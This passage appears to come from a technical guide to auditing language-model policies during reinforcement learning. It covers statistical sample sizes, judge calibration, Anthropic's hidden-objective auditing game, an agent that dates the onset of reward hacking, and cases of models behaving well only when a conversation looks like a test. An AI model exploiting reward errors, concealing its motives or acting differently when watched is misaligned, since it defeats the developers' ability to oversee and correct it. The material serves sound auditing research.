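independent ones. With eight replies to each of 40 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, 320 labels are worth about 71. Reading one reply per prompt avoids this loss.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose auditors read $n$ randomly chosen passes and find nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of all passes is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

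$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To bound the harmful share at 1%, an auditor therefore needs to read 300 outputs and find none harmful, which takes about 10 hours at two minutes each. Bounding it at 0.1% takes 3,000 such outputs and 100 hours.

These bounds assume that the readers recognise every harmful output. If they miss 30% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 only bounds the harmful share at 1.4%. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers, and a miss rate that high would raise the bound to 2.9%.

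Showing that harm has increased takes more reading than bounding it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, auditors need about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

outputs at each of the two points. For a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% this is about 1,550, or 3,100 in total. With 300 outputs at each point, the chance of detecting the same rise is less than one in four, although harm has tripled.

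Large changes are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 5% takes about 200 outputs at each point, and a random sample of 30 outputs has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in 10% of all outputs. The invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment appeared in all 100 outputs inspected, so reading a handful would have exposed them. A modest audit is therefore likely to catch an exploit only once it has become common.

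Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If auditors test ten checkpoints for a rise and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent. A stricter threshold for each test lowers that chance but requires larger samples to detect the same rise.

Rare, severe harm is the hardest to detect. Suppose one in 100,000 replies that the validator passes contains usable instructions for a weapon. A sample of 3,000 passed replies has a 97% chance of containing none of these. An auditor would have to check 300,000 passed replies and find no such instructions to rule out a rate that high, which is about five years of full-time work for one person. With one harmful reply in 100,000, a service that sends ten million passed replies a day would send about 100 that contain weapon instructions.

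Auditors need fewer samples if they sample where the harm is likely to occur. If a policy gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 outputs, and only in response to the 1% of prompts that concern weapons, the rate for those prompts is one in 1,000. Auditors can rule out that rate with 3,000 clean outputs to weapons prompts. They can also write prompts designed to provoke the harm. One confirmed example proves that the policy can produce it, but a failed search only bounds the rate for prompts like those they tried.

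### Combining human labels with automated scores

Automated scores can make a human sample more precise without replacing it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general method for this. A model scores a large set of $N$ outputs, people label a small set of $n$, and the small set provides an estimate of the model's average error. If $f$ is the automated score and $Y$ is the human label, the estimated average is

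$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{average automated score}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)}_{\text{average error on labelled outputs}}$$

Suppose a reference judge scores 50,000 passed outputs and flags 2.0% of them. People label 500 others from the same source and find 17 harmful (3.4%). The judge flags 11 of the 500 (2.2%), including 10 of the 17. Its flags are therefore 1.2 points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 2.0% + 1.2% = 3.2%. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

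$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

which is 1.1 points here, compared with 1.6 points for the human labels alone. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, because the labelled outputs reveal the bias.

A poor judge can still make the confidence interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the automated scores by a weight chosen from the data, which can be zero so that the estimate uses only the human labels.

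*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a rule for how much labelling this saves when comparing two systems, and tests the method on six machine-translation datasets. The fraction of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the systems' difference in human score and their difference in automated score. The two systems could be two checkpoints of a policy. For a single policy, the correlation is between the human and automated scores themselves. In the invented example, this correlation is 0.72, which saves about half of the labels.

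When harm is rare, this squared correlation is roughly the share of harm that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are right. By the rough figures from Lee and colleagues' audit of Jev, Qwen3Guard caught about half of the harm that Jev had passed, and one in nine of its "unsafe" flags was right, so using it would have reduced the number of labels needed by only about 6%. In an audit of passed outputs, the validator's own verdict saves no labels because it is the same for every output.

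The usual interval can also fail when harmful outputs are very rare. If neither people nor the judge find any harmful outputs in the labelled sample, the estimated error has no variance, and the interval's width falls almost to zero. In that case, the $3/n$ bound is safer to report.

### Why the labels must be fresh

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. Auditors who reuse labels from before training break this assumption. Suppose the judge flagged 3.0% of the starting policy's outputs and people found 3.2% harmful, giving a correction of 0.2 points. After training, the judge flags 1.0%. Adding the old correction gives an estimated harm rate of 1.2%, an apparent drop of 2 points. But if the policy has learned a kind of harm that the judge misses, the true rate could still be 3.2%.

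*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct for the judge's errors. The method measures how often the judge is right on good outputs and on bad ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true share of good outputs from the judge's verdicts. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid with old labels if only the share of bad outputs changes. But it assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same, and a policy that learns to exploit the judge changes them.

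For example, a judge might catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones before training. Afterwards, 5% of outputs are harmful, but the judge catches only 20% of them, so it flags 2.9% of all outputs. The correction based on the old error rates gives

$$\frac{0.029 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} \approx 1.2\%$$

less than a quarter of the true rate. This method is also imprecise when harm is rare. By the team's own formula, even with fresh labels, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of output gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone if fewer than about 6% of outputs are harmful.

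A small fresh sample can test whether an old calibration still holds. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a judge's scores on one policy and then checked the calibration on four others, using the same Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 stood in for the human labels. The calibration held for three of the policies, but the calibrated scores greatly overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. Comparing prompts would not have revealed this failure, because they were the same for every policy. When the test fails, Landesberg and Narayan either recalibrate with new labels or decline to report a score. Intervals built from uncalibrated judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions.

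Passing this test shows only that the errors average out. A judge that underrates careful refusals and overrates disguised compliance could have an average error of zero, so auditors should also look at the errors for each kind of prompt.

### A search for a hidden objective

Sample-size formulas assume that auditors recognise a problem when they see it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective planted in a model. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to exploit the errors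 described in the documents.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace a given odd behaviour to the reward model's errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | succeeded | 10 |
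| 4 | Conversations with the model only | failed | more than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Teams 1 and 2 used them to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the pretraining sample. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have found the same documents for team 1. Team 3 prompted the model to continue a supposedly private note, saw that the continuations mentioned reward models, and planned to search the data for those mentions. But the team found the documents slightly sooner by searching for an odd name that recurred in the training data.

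Team 4 noticed odd behaviour but identified fewer than 15% of the model's exploits and never found their common cause. Similarly, an auditor who reads only a policy's outputs may notice something alarming, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but cannot tell from it which other faults to expect.

The game was unrealistically easy in one respect, because a real training set is unlikely to contain documents that explain what is wrong with the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams, which differed in size and background as well as in access.

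Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B but did not run another game with human teams. After training the model to conceal its objective, they had Claude question it in 100 conversations per setting. The model almost never revealed the objective, even when Claude knew what it was. Two indirect methods that had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model also failed.

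However, the model still exploited the reward-model errors as often as before, so training had hidden only its explanation of the behaviour. Counting what a model does is therefore more robust than asking it about its motives. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the errors, but they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team uncover the hidden objective.

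### Finding when reward hacking begins

Auditors of a training run have the validator's scores for outputs from every stage, which the teams in the game mostly lacked. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches such records for the onset of reward hacking. It has access to the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bias or the clean reward. It compares early and late outputs to find a pattern that has spread, measures how common the pattern is at several training steps, and narrows down where the rise began.

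The table gives the results of the version based on Qwen3.5-plus. The ranges reflect the different thresholds that could define the onset.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
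| Medical, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent detected hacking in all six cases. It dated four of them within the range and the other two 5 and 6 steps too early. Each run cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs and their reasoning at each of 16 steps, missed three cases. General coding agents detected hacking in every run, but one of them dated it 302 steps too early.

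The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the medical run with the word bias, it described the exploit as inflated length, even though it cited the favoured phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on the description alone might have penalised long answers and left the word bias in place.

The agent's false-alarm rate is unknown because Wang and colleagues evaluated it only on runs where hacking occurred, although CHERRL also had two runs without hacking that they could have used to test it. This matters because most runs may be clean. If 10 runs in 100 involve hacking and the agent catches them all but also raises an alarm in 20% of clean runs, only 10 of its 28 alarms will be correct. The planted biases left obvious traces in the wording or layout, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the method would find subtler exploits.

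They recommend much the same search to human auditors. The auditor finds a suspicious habit, measures it at widely spaced checkpoints and then reads more closely where it starts to become more common. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough, since an early trial of the agent with another model did this and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

### Responding to a positive finding

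Before acting on a suspected rise in harm, the developer should have a second person label the outputs without seeing the first verdict. In PROBE, for example, a program confirmed none of the judge's flags for one rule. If the harm is severe, one confirmed example is reason enough to pause the run without waiting for a precise rate.

| Response | What it achieves | What it requires afterwards |
|---|---|---|
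| Stop the run | Prevents further damage | An audit of whichever checkpoint the developer keeps |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Discards what the policy learned later | An audit of that checkpoint, and a different reward before training resumes |
| Repair the validator | Removes a known error | New agreement figures on current outputs, and a search for new exploits |
| Change the reward | Alters what the validator's errors teach | A pilot run, then audits from the start of the new run |

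If the exploit began between steps 301 and 443, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before step 301, but even there the exploit may occur too rarely for a few hundred outputs to reveal it. Resuming training with the same validator would probably reproduce the exploit, because the policy and the validator's flaw would both still be there.

If the validator is repaired but the policy is not rolled back, the policy will still write the exploit often, and any version that the repaired validator passes will earn rewards immediately. Doing both is therefore usually safer. Even then, the policy can find new exploits. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had first exploited, another took its place within 20 steps, and the policy trained on Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model found mostly new faults. The next audit therefore has to include open-ended reading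 of the policy's outputs as well as a count of the old exploit.

Changing the reward can help even if the validator stays the same, as Lee and colleagues' comparison of probability and pass/fail rewards suggests. But it can also let the model being trained gain reward from a validator error that was previously harmless, so audits of the old run are not evidence about the new one. Whichever response the developer chooses, the follow-up audit needs new prompts and new labels.

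### Behaviour outside the sample

A clean sample bounds harm only for the kind of situation it came from. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test but badly in some other conversations. Auditors would learn nothing about its behavior in those other conversations by reading 3,000 clean test conversations, or even 300,000. Sampling from real use helps if the model cannot detect that anyone will check those conversations, but any harm found this way has already reached users.

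A model's behaviour can depend on something that the sample lacks, as it did in Anthropic's game. Marks and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which described a new, fictitious preference of reward models for code blocks. When they then asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. This habit was absent from both its training and its earlier outputs, so an audit of those outputs could not have found it.
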